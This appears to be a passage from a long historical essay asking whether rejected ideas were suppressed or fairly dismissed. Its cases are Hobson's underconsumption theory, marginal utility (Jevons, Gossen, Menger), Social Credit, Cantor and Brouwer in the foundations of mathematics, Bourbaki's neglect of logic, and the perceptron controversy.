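The London refusal was a formal decision, but it apparently resulted from one professor's informal advice. The evidence about the Charity Organisation Society is weaker, because nobody gave Hobson a reason and he inferred the connection with his book. He also told the story 46 years later, by which time he had long thought of himself as a heretic. In *Confessions of an Economic Heretic* (1938), he wrote that "the best weapon is a refusal to discuss" (quoted in Hillman and Ursprung, 2016, *Academic Exclusion*).

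Hobson was still able to publish. Hillman and Ursprung note that he published some 50 books, as well as articles in two leading American economics journals. His article on neo-classical economics (Hobson, 1925) took up 47 pages of *Political Science Quarterly*. But he had no university post, and so lacked the company of other scholars and students who might have developed his theory.

Hillman and Ursprung think that other economists excluded Hobson because of his socialism. His socialism may explain some of his later treatment, but it doesn't explain the first refusals well. By Hobson's own account, he still had faith in orthodox economics until Mummery persuaded him about saving, and the University of Exeter biography says he turned sharply to the left after he was excluded. Alfred Marshall, who dominated British economics for a generation, simply thought Hobson was badly trained. Hillman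 and Ursprung also have a stake in the subject, since they end their paper with an account of how a journal twice rejected their own work on academic exclusion.

### What Keynes accepted and what he rejected

Keynes accepted Hobson and Mummery's central claim that too little consumption can hold production below what a country's workers and equipment could produce. He also credited them with the first explicit statement that present and expected demand for goods leads to the creation of new capital, which a wish to save doesn't do by itself.

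A hypothetical economy can produce goods worth 100 a year with everyone at work. At that income people consume 80 and save 20, but businesses have a use for only 12 worth of new equipment. The disagreement is about what happens to the excess saving of 8.

In Hobson's account, people earn 100 and save 20, and businesses invest all 20. This leaves businesses with 8 more in equipment than they need, so they can't sell everything it produces and cut back. Keynes called this "the root of Hobson's mistake", because businesses build surplus equipment only when they misjudge the future. In Keynes's account, businesses invest 12, so total spending is 92 and they can't sell everything they make. They reduce production, and incomes fall. If people consume 50 cents less for each dollar of income they lose, production stops falling at 84. People then consume 72 and save 12, which matches what businesses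 want to invest. There is no surplus equipment, but the country produces 16% less than it could.

Hobson and Mummery had expected the objection that a fall in interest rates would prevent excess saving from causing a slump. They answered that a lower return on saving could restore the balance only by making people spend more or produce less. People seldom spend more when their incomes are falling, and producing less is the slump itself. Keynes thought the answer incomplete because they had no theory of what determines the interest rate. In his own theory, the rate depends largely on how much money people want to hold, so it can stay too high for businesses to invest what others would save.

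Hobson's mistake affected his remedy. If slumps come from too much equipment, as he thought, more investment makes them worse, so he wanted to move income from the rich to the poor, who would spend it. In Keynes's theory, a government can also invest more itself. Later events therefore vindicated Hobson's claim that demand can fall short, but supported his explanation much less. The socialist economist G. D. H. Cole gave Hobson more credit, and regarded the Keynesian revolution as really Hobson's.

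### A lack of evidence or a biased profession?

Akerlof and Michaillat have a model of how a field gets stuck, which they apply to underconsumption. Their example is Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer who published a theory similar to Hobson's in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1887. They don't mention Hobson himself. Silas Macvane, a Harvard professor, replied to Crocker in the same journal that capital could exceed the demand for it only if employers offered workers more than they were willing to take, and that this was absurd. At the end of his book *The Cause of Hard Times* (1895), Crocker complained that no professional economist had ever publicly accepted his theory, although several had tried to refute it in print or had told him privately that they disagreed.

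Akerlof and Michaillat conclude that the theory languished for almost half a century because economists had no test to distinguish it from the orthodox one. The Great Depression provided that test, and after Keynes's book economists stopped calling the idea absurd.

This is plausible as far as the lack of evidence goes. Slumps were common in the nineteenth century, and one had prompted Mummery's argument, but without good figures for national income, saving and investment, an economist could always blame them on a bank failure or a bad harvest. The case gives less support to the other half of their model, in which established scientists favour candidates who share their approach. Neither Crocker nor Hobson had a chair, so they had no students for a biased judge to turn down. Crocker also got a hearing and a reasoned reply, and although the reply was wrong, it was criticism rather than gatekeeping.

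Economists lacked a theory as well as better evidence. Even after the Depression began in 1929, most of them didn't know how to interpret it until Keynes supplied a theory of interest and investment. That theory needed no new data, and somebody could have attempted it in the 1890s if Hobson's argument had attracted able critics.

### Jevons and the authority of Mill

Hobson's generation of English economists grew up during a revolt against authority. In the preface to *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), William Stanley Jevons complained that John Stuart Mill had declared that the laws of value left nothing for any future writer to clear up. He wrote that other sciences didn't let the weight of such opinions restrict the free examination of new ones. The final section of his book is headed "The Noxious Influence of Authority". Jevons thought that the value of a good depends on the usefulness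 of the last unit people consume, while Mill and Ricardo had mostly explained it by the cost of production. He presented an outline of his theory in 1862, and by his account the audience received it "without a word of interest or belief".

Jevons charged that the writings of Mill and his followers dominated university teaching so thoroughly that they obstructed free inquiry, and that a "Mill faction" put its own lecturers and examiners into posts wherever it could. De Marchi (1973), in *The Noxious Influence of Authority*, calls the first charge undeniable. To test the second, he examined five elections to professorships between 1861 and 1872 in which Mill's circle was involved and a critic had some chance of winning.

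The faction was badly organised. At Cambridge in 1863 Mill supported Henry Fawcett, but Mill's close ally John Cairnes supported Leonard Courtney, whose economic views differed from both of theirs. Courtney's old college, St John's, gave him 16 votes, another of its members 20, and Fawcett 2. This split probably let Fawcett win. Mill and Cairnes again backed different candidates at University College London in 1872, and Courtney, again Cairnes's choice, got the chair.

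In 1866 Mill wrote a testimonial for Jevons, who was elected to a chair in Manchester. Mill admired Jevons's book on Britain's coal supply and apparently hadn't come across his new theory of value. As De Marchi points out, someone determined to keep out rival theories would have checked Jevons's views.

Five elections are a small sample, but they are better evidence than a disappointed author's suspicions. The actual exclusions De Marchi describes were mostly religious and political. King's College London, for instance, thought Leone Levi the best person for a permanent post but gave it to him only after he joined the Church of England.

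Jevons's first charge remains, since a textbook can dominate a field without a faction to enforce it. Students learned from Mill which questions in economics were still open, and examiners marked them on what Mill had written. When Jevons failed to come first in an examination in 1860, he blamed a professor's loyalty to Mill. Even so, indifference delayed him more than opposition did. He had a chair within six years and a published book within eleven, and his approach to value was widely accepted by the end of the century.

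### A book that hardly anyone read

In August 1878 Jevons found out that somebody had anticipated him. A friend, Professor Adamson, had seen a brief mention of a German book on pleasure and pain by Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a retired Prussian official. Adamson advertised for the book without success, then found a copy in a bookseller's catalogue. Gossen published it in 1854 and claimed in it that he deserved the same honours in economics as Copernicus in astronomy.

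Gossen's first principle is that each further amount of the same pleasure adds less than the one before. From this he derived a rule for dividing limited resources: the last portion spent on each pleasure should add the same amount. Suppose that an hour of music is worth 10 at the start and an hour of reading is worth 6, and that each falls by 1 for every hour already spent on it. Someone with eight free hours does best with *x* hours of music and *y* of reading such that

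$$10-x=6-y,\qquad x+y=8,$$

which gives six hours of music and two of reading. A little more of either is then worth 4. Economists still teach a version of this rule, with prices added.

Jevons admitted that Gossen's book had completely anticipated the general principles of his own theory. But there is no sign that any leading economist had read Gossen and warned others against him. The Amsterdam economist N. G. Pierson told Jevons that he had never seen the book quoted, and that even Wilhelm Roscher's very thorough history of German economics didn't mention it. Gossen had no university post or students and, as far as Jevons could discover, no other publications. He had filled many of the book's 278 pages with formulas that few economists of the time could follow. Gossen had been dead for twenty years when Jevons heard of him.

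Jevons knew from experience how easily earlier work is overlooked. He couldn't read German. He got a copy of the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 book on the theory of wealth in 1872 but took years to study it properly, and even then he couldn't follow some of the mathematics. In the 1879 edition of his own book, he listed all the mathematical works on economics he could find so that later writers wouldn't have to start over.

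The neglect of Gossen probably delayed economics by less than the 17 years between his book and Jevons's, because others kept reaching the same idea. The French engineer Jules Dupuit had worked out much of it in the 1840s, and Léon Walras reached it independently in Lausanne in the 1870s.

### Did Schmoller keep the Austrians out of Germany?

Carl Menger of Vienna published another independent version in 1871, without equations, and dedicated it to Roscher. Roscher belonged to the German historical school, whose members thought economists should study institutions and statistics before building general theories. In 1883 Menger argued in a second book that history can't supply the exact theory economics needs. Gustav Schmoller, the school's leader in Berlin, reviewed it harshly in the journal he edited. When Menger replied with a pamphlet in 1884, Schmoller sent his copy back and announced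 this in the journal.

Friedrich Hayek, a later member of Menger's Austrian school, gave the strongest account of the consequences in his 1934 introduction to Menger's collected works. Hayek wrote that Schmoller publicly declared followers of the abstract school unfit to teach in German universities and had enough influence to exclude Menger's followers completely.

Some of this is well founded. Schmoller advised Friedrich Althoff, who controlled university appointments in Prussia for 25 years. In an 1897 address as rector of Berlin University, Schmoller said that neither a strict follower of Adam Smith nor a strict Marxist could count as a fully adequate teacher. He was unusually open about who should not get a chair, though he named Smith and Marx, not Menger.

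"Complete" exclusion is an exaggeration. Althoff had no authority over universities outside Prussia. Eugen von Philippovich, an Austrian economist sympathetic to Menger's theory, held a chair at Freiburg, in Baden, from 1885 to 1893, and German students widely used his textbook, which taught the new theory of value. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, one of Menger's main followers, explained the theory at length in a German journal in 1886. The historian Erich Streissler has argued that earlier German textbooks already explained value partly by usefulness, so Menger's theory was less foreign in Germany than accounts of the quarrel imply.

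Menger's followers held few German chairs, but they also had posts open to them in Vienna, Prague and Innsbruck. To find out how much of the shortage Schmoller caused, a historian would need to know who the candidates for each post were and who spoke for or against them. De Marchi had this information for England.

Whatever Schmoller did, the harm fell mostly on Germany. Economists in Austria, Britain, Switzerland and elsewhere kept developing the theory, and Germans could eventually adopt their work. A field with only one centre would have had no outside work to adopt.

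### Social Credit, a reasonable rejection

C. H. Douglas, a British engineer and army major, became famous after the First World War for another theory of why people can't buy everything that industry produces. He divided a firm's payments into A, which go to people as wages, salaries and dividends, and B, which go to other organisations for expenses such as materials and bank charges. The firm's prices have to cover A + B, but people receive only A. Douglas concluded that incomes must always fall short of prices, and that the government should fill the gap by issuing new money to consumers. His movement was called Social Credit.

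The flaw is that one firm's B payments become other people's incomes. Suppose that three firms produce bread:

| Firm | Paid to people (A) | Paid to other firms (B) | Price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Mill | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Bakery | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The bakery's staff and owners receive only 50 and can't buy bread worth 100. But the three firms together pay people 30 + 20 + 50 = 100, the price of the bread. Douglas's supporters answered that farm workers have already spent their wages by the time the bread is on sale. But by then the farm is paying them for the next batch, so there is no gap between incomes and prices as long as production is steady.

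Keynes thought the theorem contained "much mere mystification", but he saw how Douglas might have come nearer the truth. Suppose the bakery pays people only 40 and puts 10 aside for an oven it won't buy this year. The price of the bread is still 100, while incomes are only 90. Some bread will go unsold unless another business spends 10 on new equipment or people consume more. This is an ordinary shortage of demand that may or may not occur, but Douglas thought he had proved the gap was permanent.

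Economists heard Douglas's case before rejecting it. A government committee on finance took evidence from him in 1930, and the Treasury economist Ralph Hawtrey debated him in public in 1933. In 1935 voters in the Canadian province of Alberta elected a Social Credit government. The courts and the federal government blocked its banking laws, so its programme was never fully tried, but no trial was needed to show that Douglas's theory contained an arithmetic mistake.

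Yet Keynes thought Douglas appealed to people largely because orthodox economists had no valid reply to much of his criticism. They could show that his theorem was wrong, but they couldn't explain the persistent unemployment that made people listen to him. If economists had taken Hobson's question seriously, they might have had a better explanation to offer the public.

### The four tests

| Idea | Available at the time? | Discouraged by influential people? | Supported later? | Could earlier work have succeeded? | Verdict |
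|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobson: too much saving causes slumps | Yes, 1889 | Yes, by his own account | In part | Perhaps, though data were poor | Some suppression |
| Jevons: value depends on the last unit | Yes, 1862 | Little sign of an organised effort | Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| Gossen: the same idea | Yes, 1854 | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Obscurity |
| Menger: the same idea | Yes, 1871 | Yes, in Germany | Yes | Yes, and it did elsewhere | Some suppression, exaggerated later |
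| Douglas: incomes always fall short | Yes, about 1920 | Yes, with reasons | No | No | Correct dismissal |

Of these delays, the one in Hobson's case may have mattered most outside universities. In Britain, about a tenth of insured workers were unemployed through much of the 1920s, while many officials and economists still recommended thrift. But Hobson's theory as it stood would have given them a doubtful reason to oppose new investment, so accepting it in 1889 would have helped much less than debating it properly.

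## What happened to rejected programmes in the foundations of mathematics?

From the 1870s to the 1920s, some of the best mathematicians fought over two questions that no proof could settle, even though mathematicians rarely argue about a proof once they have checked it and, unlike Hobson's critics, don't have to wait for data.

The older question is whether an infinite collection can exist as a finished object. Almost everybody agrees that after any whole number there is another. Georg Cantor, who taught at the provincial university of Halle, went further and treated all the whole numbers as one completed thing, a set, whose size he could compare with the sizes of other sets.

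The other question is whether a proof that something exists has to show how to find it. Take the claim that there are two irrational numbers *a* and *b* for which *aᵇ* is rational. Try √2 to the power √2. If the result is rational, that is the pair. If it is irrational, raise it to the power √2 again:

$$\left(\sqrt2^{\sqrt2}\right)^{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2^{\,2}=2.$$

So a pair exists either way, but the argument doesn't show which one. It relies on the law of excluded middle, which holds that a statement is either true or false even if nobody can tell which.

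### Kronecker and Cantor

Leopold Kronecker, one of Cantor's teachers in Berlin, wanted to build all of mathematics on the whole numbers. In *Kronecker's Place in History*, Harold Edwards explains what this meant in practice by comparing him with Richard Dedekind, who worked on the same problems in algebra. A much simplified example is the collection of all numbers you can get by adding and subtracting 6s and 10s. Dedekind was satisfied once he defined such a collection as an infinite set, but Kronecker wanted a method for deciding whether a given number belongs to it. In this case, the method is to check whether the number is even.

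Cantor's main discovery was that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose someone claims to have listed all the decimals between 0 and 1. Using only 4s and 5s, we can write a new decimal that differs from the first number in its first digit, from the second number in its second digit, and so on. The new number isn't on the list, so no list is complete. This is Cantor's proof of 1891; his first, from 1873, was harder. The rule for writing the missing number is explicit, and the quarrel was about treating "all the decimals" as a finished collection that has a size.

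Cantor published the result in 1874 in *Crelle's Journal*, where Kronecker sat on the editorial board. His title mentioned only a lesser theorem about algebraic numbers. The historian Joseph Dauben, in *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set Theory*, thinks Cantor chose this title to get past Kronecker. Other historians point out that Karl Weierstrass, the Berlin professor who urged Cantor to publish, was most interested in the lesser theorem. Cantor told Dedekind only that his restraint was partly due to "conditions in Berlin". The paper appeared within weeks, so Kronecker did nothing to stop it.

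Kronecker may still have affected who got the credit for a proof about algebraic numbers. In March 2025 the journalist Demian Goos found a lost letter of 30 November 1873 in which Dedekind gave Cantor the proof. Cantor published it under his own name alone. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* (2026), Cantor feared that Kronecker, who disliked Dedekind, would block a joint paper. The letter shows that the proof was Dedekind's, but not why Cantor left out his name.

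The documented delays came before and after that paper. In 1870 Kronecker tried to talk Cantor's colleague Heinrich Heine out of publishing an article in the journal and managed to delay it, which Heine complained about in letters at the time. In July 1877 Cantor finished a paper proving that a square has no more points than one of its sides. Roughly, the proof interleaves the digits of a point's two coordinates to get a single number. By Dauben's account, Kronecker delayed this paper too. Quanta Magazine puts the delay at several months, until Weierstrass and others intervened. The paper came out in 1878, and Cantor never submitted to the journal again.

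Edwards found little evidence for the popular story that Kronecker drove Cantor mad, or for the aggressive Kronecker it depicts. Cantor also fell out with people on his own side, including Weierstrass, and Kronecker insisted that a mathematical disagreement shouldn't spoil a friendship. Edwards isn't neutral, since he wants mathematicians to take up Kronecker's work again. Dauben is less forgiving of Kronecker, who called Cantor a renegade and a corrupter of youth, but attributes Cantor's breakdowns mainly to manic depression. Quanta Magazine takes the harshest view and adds that Kronecker blocked Cantor's appointment in Berlin in 1883. Even on the harsher reading, Cantor lost some months and a better job because of Kronecker, but he kept his post at Halle and published his main papers on infinite sets in a rival journal, *Mathematische Annalen*.

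In 1885 Cantor's friend and supporter Gösta Mittag-Leffler, who edited *Acta Mathematica*, suggested that Cantor withdraw a paper on ordered sets that was already in proof. Cantor agreed, and the paper didn't appear in his lifetime.

Set theory won acceptance anyway, though not immediately. In 1900 David Hilbert of Göttingen, soon to be the most influential mathematician in Germany, put a problem of Cantor's first on his list of 23 for the new century. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the unrestricted idea of a set, so the sceptics had been right that something was wrong, and in 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms meant to avoid such contradictions. Before writing a paper in 1907, Felix Hausdorff still thought it wise to ask Hilbert whether the *Annalen* would exclude set theory as a field. Hilbert agreed to take the paper, and seven years later Hausdorff published the textbook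 from which a generation learned the subject.

Kronecker's own programme did much worse than Cantor's. In *Style and Rigor in Mathematics*, Edwards writes that mathematicians overruled it at the end of the nineteenth century and never revived it. Kronecker was partly responsible, because he never wrote out his plan for the foundations and even admirers found his other work painfully hard to read.

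### Brouwer's objection and Hilbert's answer

The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wrote his programme out. He made his name in topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, but his doctoral thesis of 1907 had already criticised Hilbert's views on foundations. In Brouwer's view, which he called intuitionism, mathematics consists of constructions that people carry out in their minds. Saying that a number exists means that one can construct it, and saying that a statement is false means that one can derive a contradiction from it. One can always check every case in a finite collection, but this may be impossible in an infinite one, and then nobody is entitled to assume that the statement must be either true or false.

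At a congress in 1920 Brouwer asked whether every real number has a decimal expansion, and answered no. An example in the same spirit starts with a search through the digits of π for a thousand 7s in a row. If they first occur at place *n*, let

$$d=(-0.1)^n, \qquad r = 1+d,$$

and if they never occur, let *d* = 0. Anyone can calculate *r* as accurately as they like, because after checking *N* digits without success they know it to within 10⁻ᴺ. But *r* begins with 0 if *n* is odd and with 1 if *n* is even. As long as nobody knows whether the 7s occur, nobody can write down even the first digit of *r*. Most mathematicians would say that *r* has a first digit and we don't happen to know it. Brouwer thought that there was no fact of the matter yet.

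Many people disliked Brouwer's programme. Hausdorff called it "castration mathematics", according to *Brouwer and Hausdorff* (Rowe, 2024). But Hermann Weyl, Hilbert's most gifted former student, announced in 1921 that Brouwer was the revolution. Hilbert replied that this was only an attempted coup and bound to fail. He later compared giving up the law of excluded middle to forbidding a boxer to use his fists.

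Hilbert had a clever mathematical answer to Brouwer. He proposed treating a proof as a string of symbols, like the record of a chess game, with the rules of logic as the legal moves. He would then show, using only simple reasoning about finite strings that Brouwer would accept, that no legal game can end in 0 = 1. Mathematicians could go on using infinite sets and the excluded middle, and their critics would have to admit that this was harmless.

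In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that this can't work as Hilbert intended, because a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone by simpler means. Gödel also showed in 1933 that any contradiction in ordinary arithmetic would yield one in Brouwer's stricter version, so the excluded middle adds no risk of contradiction there. That is part of what Hilbert wanted, but it didn't answer Brouwer's objection, which was that the forbidden proofs didn't establish what they appeared to. He had never claimed that they would lead to contradictions.

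### The removal of Brouwer

Brouwer had been an associate editor of *Mathematische Annalen*, then the most prestigious journal in mathematics, for over a decade when Hilbert set out to remove him. The fullest account is *The War of the Frogs and the Mice* (1990), by the logician Dirk van Dalen.

Hilbert gave Brouwer and Einstein different reasons for dropping Brouwer from the journal in October 1928. His letter to Brouwer cited "the incompatibility of our views on fundamental matters", which sounds like a reference to intuitionism. Ten days earlier, he had told Einstein, one of the journal's four chief editors, that Brouwer had insulted him and other Germans by campaigning against their attendance at that summer's international congress in Bologna, which Brouwer thought humiliated Germany. He added that Brouwer was hostile to friendly foreign colleagues and that the journal should keep its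 base in Göttingen. Hilbert was seriously ill and feared that Brouwer would take over after his death.

Einstein refused to sign. Constantin Carathéodory, another chief editor, thought Brouwer had done more for the journal than any other editor, and travelled to the Netherlands to beg him to leave quietly for the sake of Hilbert's health. Brouwer answered that he would treat Hilbert as a man of unsound mind if Mrs Hilbert and the doctor asked him in writing to do so. The reply lost him most of his sympathisers. Lawyers disagreed about whether Hilbert could dismiss Brouwer, so the publisher dissolved the entire board at the end of the year and let Hilbert appoint a new one.

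Rowe thinks intuitionism had very little to do with this, and puts more weight on the rivalry between Göttingen and Berlin and on the politics left over from the war. *Ce périodique foncièrement international* (van Dalen and Remmert, 2007) lists the foundational dispute as one of at least three causes. Hilbert's letter to Einstein supports Rowe's view. So does the journal's record, because Hilbert was content for it to publish three of Brouwer's intuitionist papers between 1925 and 1927, even though he called such mathematics a coup.

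### What did the chill cost?

The formal decision removed Brouwer's name from a title page, but it didn't forbid anyone to work on intuitionism or submit papers about it. Richard Courant, who acted for Hilbert, even proposed that the publisher offer to print Brouwer's views on foundations, though nobody knows whether the letter went out.

What followed was informal, and there is less evidence for it. Van Dalen writes that the Göttingen side ignored Brouwer from then on and that he chose to isolate himself. He published only two small papers in topology in the 1930s, and continued to work on intuitionism with a couple of followers. The best sign that others had something to fear is a letter that Hilbert's ally Harald Bohr drafted on New Year's Eve but never sent. It was meant to teach the Berlin mathematician Erhard Schmidt that it was dangerous even to telephone Brouwer.

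van Dalen concludes that constructive mathematics, the broader name for mathematics that requires existence proofs to produce the object, suffered a setback from which it took some forty years to recover. He doubts that it would ever have become the dominant view, but thinks it could have become a recognised speciality. That second claim is reasonable. It is harder to say how much of the forty years was due to Hilbert. Weyl had withdrawn from the fight well before 1928, and Rowe describes Brouwer's technical papers as nearly unreadable. Nor did the subject stop. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting published exact rules for intuitionistic logic in 1930. The clearest loss is the work that Brouwer himself would have done, and the affair probably also left the movement without anyone who could recruit for it.

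### From Bishop to the proof assistants

The recovery started with Errett Bishop, an American already well known for his work in ordinary analysis, the theory behind calculus. In *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967), he rebuilt much of it by constructive methods. Hilbert's side had always said that restricting mathematics to such methods would cripple it. Bishop's book was the best reply yet, because it relied little on Brouwer's philosophy and contained theorems that any mathematician could accept.

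The drawback was that some theorems changed a little. In ordinary analysis, a continuous curve that starts below zero and ends above it must cross zero somewhere. Take a curve that rises from −1, runs level at height *d* across its middle third, and then rises to 1, where *d* is the tiny number from the π example. The curve crosses zero before the level stretch if *d* is positive and after it if *d* is negative. So anyone who could say roughly where the crossing is would learn something about the 7s in π that nobody knows. The constructive theorem instead gives a point where the curve is as close to zero as we like, which is usually all that people need for calculation.

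In the 1970s the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf designed a formal language, type theory, in which a constructive proof is also a computer program. A proof that there is always a larger prime, for instance, is a program that takes any number and returns a larger prime, together with evidence that it is prime. This suits proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Several of the main ones, including Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Lean, use type theories related to Martin-Löf's. Xavier Leroy and colleagues used Coq to build CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly.

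Brouwer's claim that constructing an object tells you more than proving it can't fail to exist is now beyond dispute, and software of practical value depends on it. His further claim, that the second kind of proof is illegitimate, has convinced very few people. Nearly all mathematicians use the excluded middle without thinking about it. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, also uses it, even though Lean's underlying language doesn't require it. Other successful proof assistants, such as Isabelle/HOL, have been based on ordinary logic from the start, so computer-checked proof would almost certainly have arrived without Brouwer.

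Bishop's constructive analysis might have appeared some decades earlier if the subject had received attention sooner, because the work didn't require computers. Proof assistants did, so a friendlier reception at Göttingen in 1928 probably would not have produced the first serious one, Automath, much before the late 1960s.

### Bourbaki and logic

The Bourbaki group, Hilbert's heirs in France, took little interest in the logic developed since Gödel. These mostly French mathematicians began in the 1930s to write a long series of textbooks, starting from set theory, under the joint pseudonym Nicolas Bourbaki. Their books became the model of good style in much of the world. One member, Pierre Cartier, later said that the group never seriously considered logic, and that Jean Dieudonné, who did most of the writing, was very vocal against it.

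Their own logical system was odd. Hilbert had invented an operator, which Bourbaki wrote as τ, that picks out an object with a given property if there is one. "Something is red" then becomes "the object that τ picks out for redness is red", and the words "there is" disappear. The trouble is length. If a formula has *L* signs and the variable occurs *k* times, each occurrence gives way to a τ followed by a copy of the formula, so the new length is

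$$L-k+k(L+1)=(k+1)L.$$

A formula with 10 signs and three occurrences grows to 40 signs. After ten such steps, with three occurrences each time, it has more than ten million. The logician Adrian Mathias calculated that Bourbaki's definition of the number 1, written in full, takes 4,523,659,424,929 signs. Zarouali (2011) repeats this figure in *Notes et Solutions de Quelques Exercices du Livre*, which is otherwise favourable to the book.

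Nobody writes such things in full, and the group's other books hardly used the machinery. Nor is the system weak. Anacona and Pérez-Fernández (2014), in *On Bourbaki's axiomatic system for set theory*, show that it is equivalent to the standard axioms without the axiom of foundation. Mathias's main charge is about teaching. He argues in *Hilbert, Bourbaki and the scorning of logic* that textbooks in the Bourbaki tradition contain plain mistakes about logic, and that readers accept these mistakes because the authors are famous, which keeps correct teaching out. He cites the examination for French secondary-school teachers, whose mathematics syllabus ruled out any presentation of formal logic in at least ten years.

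Sanford Segal, a mathematician at Rochester, reviewed an earlier version of the argument, *The ignorance of Bourbaki*, in 1993. He granted that the group neglected Gödel at first, but called the rest an angry polemic. Bourbaki's later editions had seven pages on the subject, and the French logician Jacques Herbrand had been a close friend of the founders. The logician Lou van den Dries (1997), in an online reply also titled *The Ignorance of Bourbaki*, added that the books had been very useful to him as a student and were only meant to organise mathematics that people already understood well.

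Armand Borel, another member of Bourbaki, conceded in a memoir that the climate had been unfavourable to mathematicians with a different approach. He called this unfortunate but said that nobody had been forced to work in Bourbaki's way. Mathias (1998), in *Reply to Professor Segal*, questioned how anyone could know that, since people who couldn't get a university job would have left for industry and wouldn't appear in any count of mathematicians. He also passed on the story of a logician who said he had got tenure by pretending to share his department's view that "real men don't do logic".

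This is a good objection to Borel but poor evidence for Mathias. Neither side can count the missing people, and the logician is anonymous. The syllabus is the strongest evidence in the case, and it was a formal rule, although Mathias can only suggest that Bourbaki's attitude influenced it. Logic did well in Poland and the United States in the same decades. As with Schmoller and the Austrian economists, the harm was probably real but mostly local.

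### Why couldn't proofs settle it?

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions by certain rules. Kronecker, Brouwer and their opponents disagreed about the rules, so each side could produce correct work that did not persuade the other. Edwards observes that someone in Kronecker's position has no polite way to tell colleagues that their proofs don't prove what they think. Accepting the criticism would mean redoing their life's work.

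Classical mathematicians could accept constructive proofs as valid, even though constructivists rejected proofs that used the excluded middle. Even so, much of Brouwer's and Bishop's work looked to others like longer proofs of known results, which earn little credit. A young mathematician in 1930 had reason to avoid intuitionism even without fearing Hilbert, because the rewards were poor and the extra information in a constructive proof had little use until there were computers to run it.

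Bourbaki's members didn't dispute the rules. They accepted Gödel's theorems, at least eventually, but thought them irrelevant to someone working in geometry or algebra. That was a judgment about how to spend their time, so no theorem could have shown it wrong. By contrast, mathematicians can now check part of what the older quarrel was about. Lean can list the axioms on which any theorem in its library depends, including any non-constructive ones.

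## How did neural networks and the foundations of quantum theory return after being dismissed?

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published theorems about the limits of a simple kind of neural network. The theorems were correct, and this time nobody disagreed about the rules of proof. But many researchers took them to mean that all neural networks were a dead end. Neural networks now underlie nearly all leading AI systems. In the same period, most physicists regarded questions about the meaning of quantum theory as philosophy, and John Clauser struggled to find a job because he had tested one of these questions in a laboratory.

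### What Minsky and Papert proved

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early kind, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. The computer scientist Kilian Weinberger told Smithsonian Magazine that people at the time heard "You can build a brain."

*Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) defines a perceptron as a machine that makes many small tests of a picture, such as whether a certain spot is black. It multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a mistake, it adjusts the weights. If any set of weights gives the right answers, this procedure eventually finds one.

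Sometimes no such weights exist. Take two tests, each with the result 0 or 1, and suppose the machine should answer yes if exactly one of them gives 1. This is called exclusive-or. With weights *w₁* and *w₂* and threshold *θ*, the machine must meet three conditions:

$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta.$$

The first condition makes the machine answer no when both results are 0, and the others make it answer yes when only one is 1. But then *w₁* + *w₂* is more than 2*θ*, which is at least *θ*, so the machine also wrongly answers yes when both are 1, and no amount of training can fix this.

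One extra unit solves the problem. Let *h* be 1 only when both results are 1, and answer yes if

$$x_1+x_2-2h>0.5.$$

The left side is 0 when the two results are the same and 1 when they differ. The extra unit forms a middle layer between the tests and the answer.

The best-known theorem in the book has the same structure. Minsky and Papert asked whether a perceptron can tell if a figure is in one piece when each test covers only a small area. They drew a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end would join the pieces, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces again. No test covers both ends, so the ends act like the two inputs of exclusive-or, and the perceptron must get one of the four figures wrong. If the tests can use scattered points instead, some of them need many hundreds of points each, even on a 100-by-100 grid.

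### How did a theorem become a verdict?

These theorems are about perceptrons without a trainable middle layer. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls that judgement the greatest mistake in the history of modern technology. It was certainly wrong, but they had presented it as a guess.

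Rosenblatt and his colleagues openly acknowledged the limits of perceptrons. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a review by Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, who complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. Block also pointed out that people, like perceptrons, are bad at telling whether a figure is in one piece. The cover of Minsky and Papert's book shows two winding figures, only one of which is in one piece, and hardly anyone can tell which by looking. Bernard Widrow, who had built networks at Stanford, thought their theorems were irrelevant because his own machines were more complicated. But neither Block nor Widrow had a good method for training networks with several layers.

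By 1969 few people were left to defend the approach. Widrow had moved to signal processing after trouble with his networks in the mid-1960s, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had stopped when its funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. The book's publication therefore can't have caused that failure, although its arguments were already circulating. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had presented related results two years before the book. Military funding for basic research then tightened generally, which made things worse for Rosenblatt, who died in a boating accident in 1971.

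In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people treated the book as the end of the matter because of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols according to rules. Its leading laboratories had money from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, and it helped their case if no serious alternative existed. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the official history, as statements by Minsky and Papert show. In 1981 Minsky remarked that there had been thousands of papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that the field had appropriated their work as proof that neural networks were universally bad, when more than half of the book was about what perceptrons could do.

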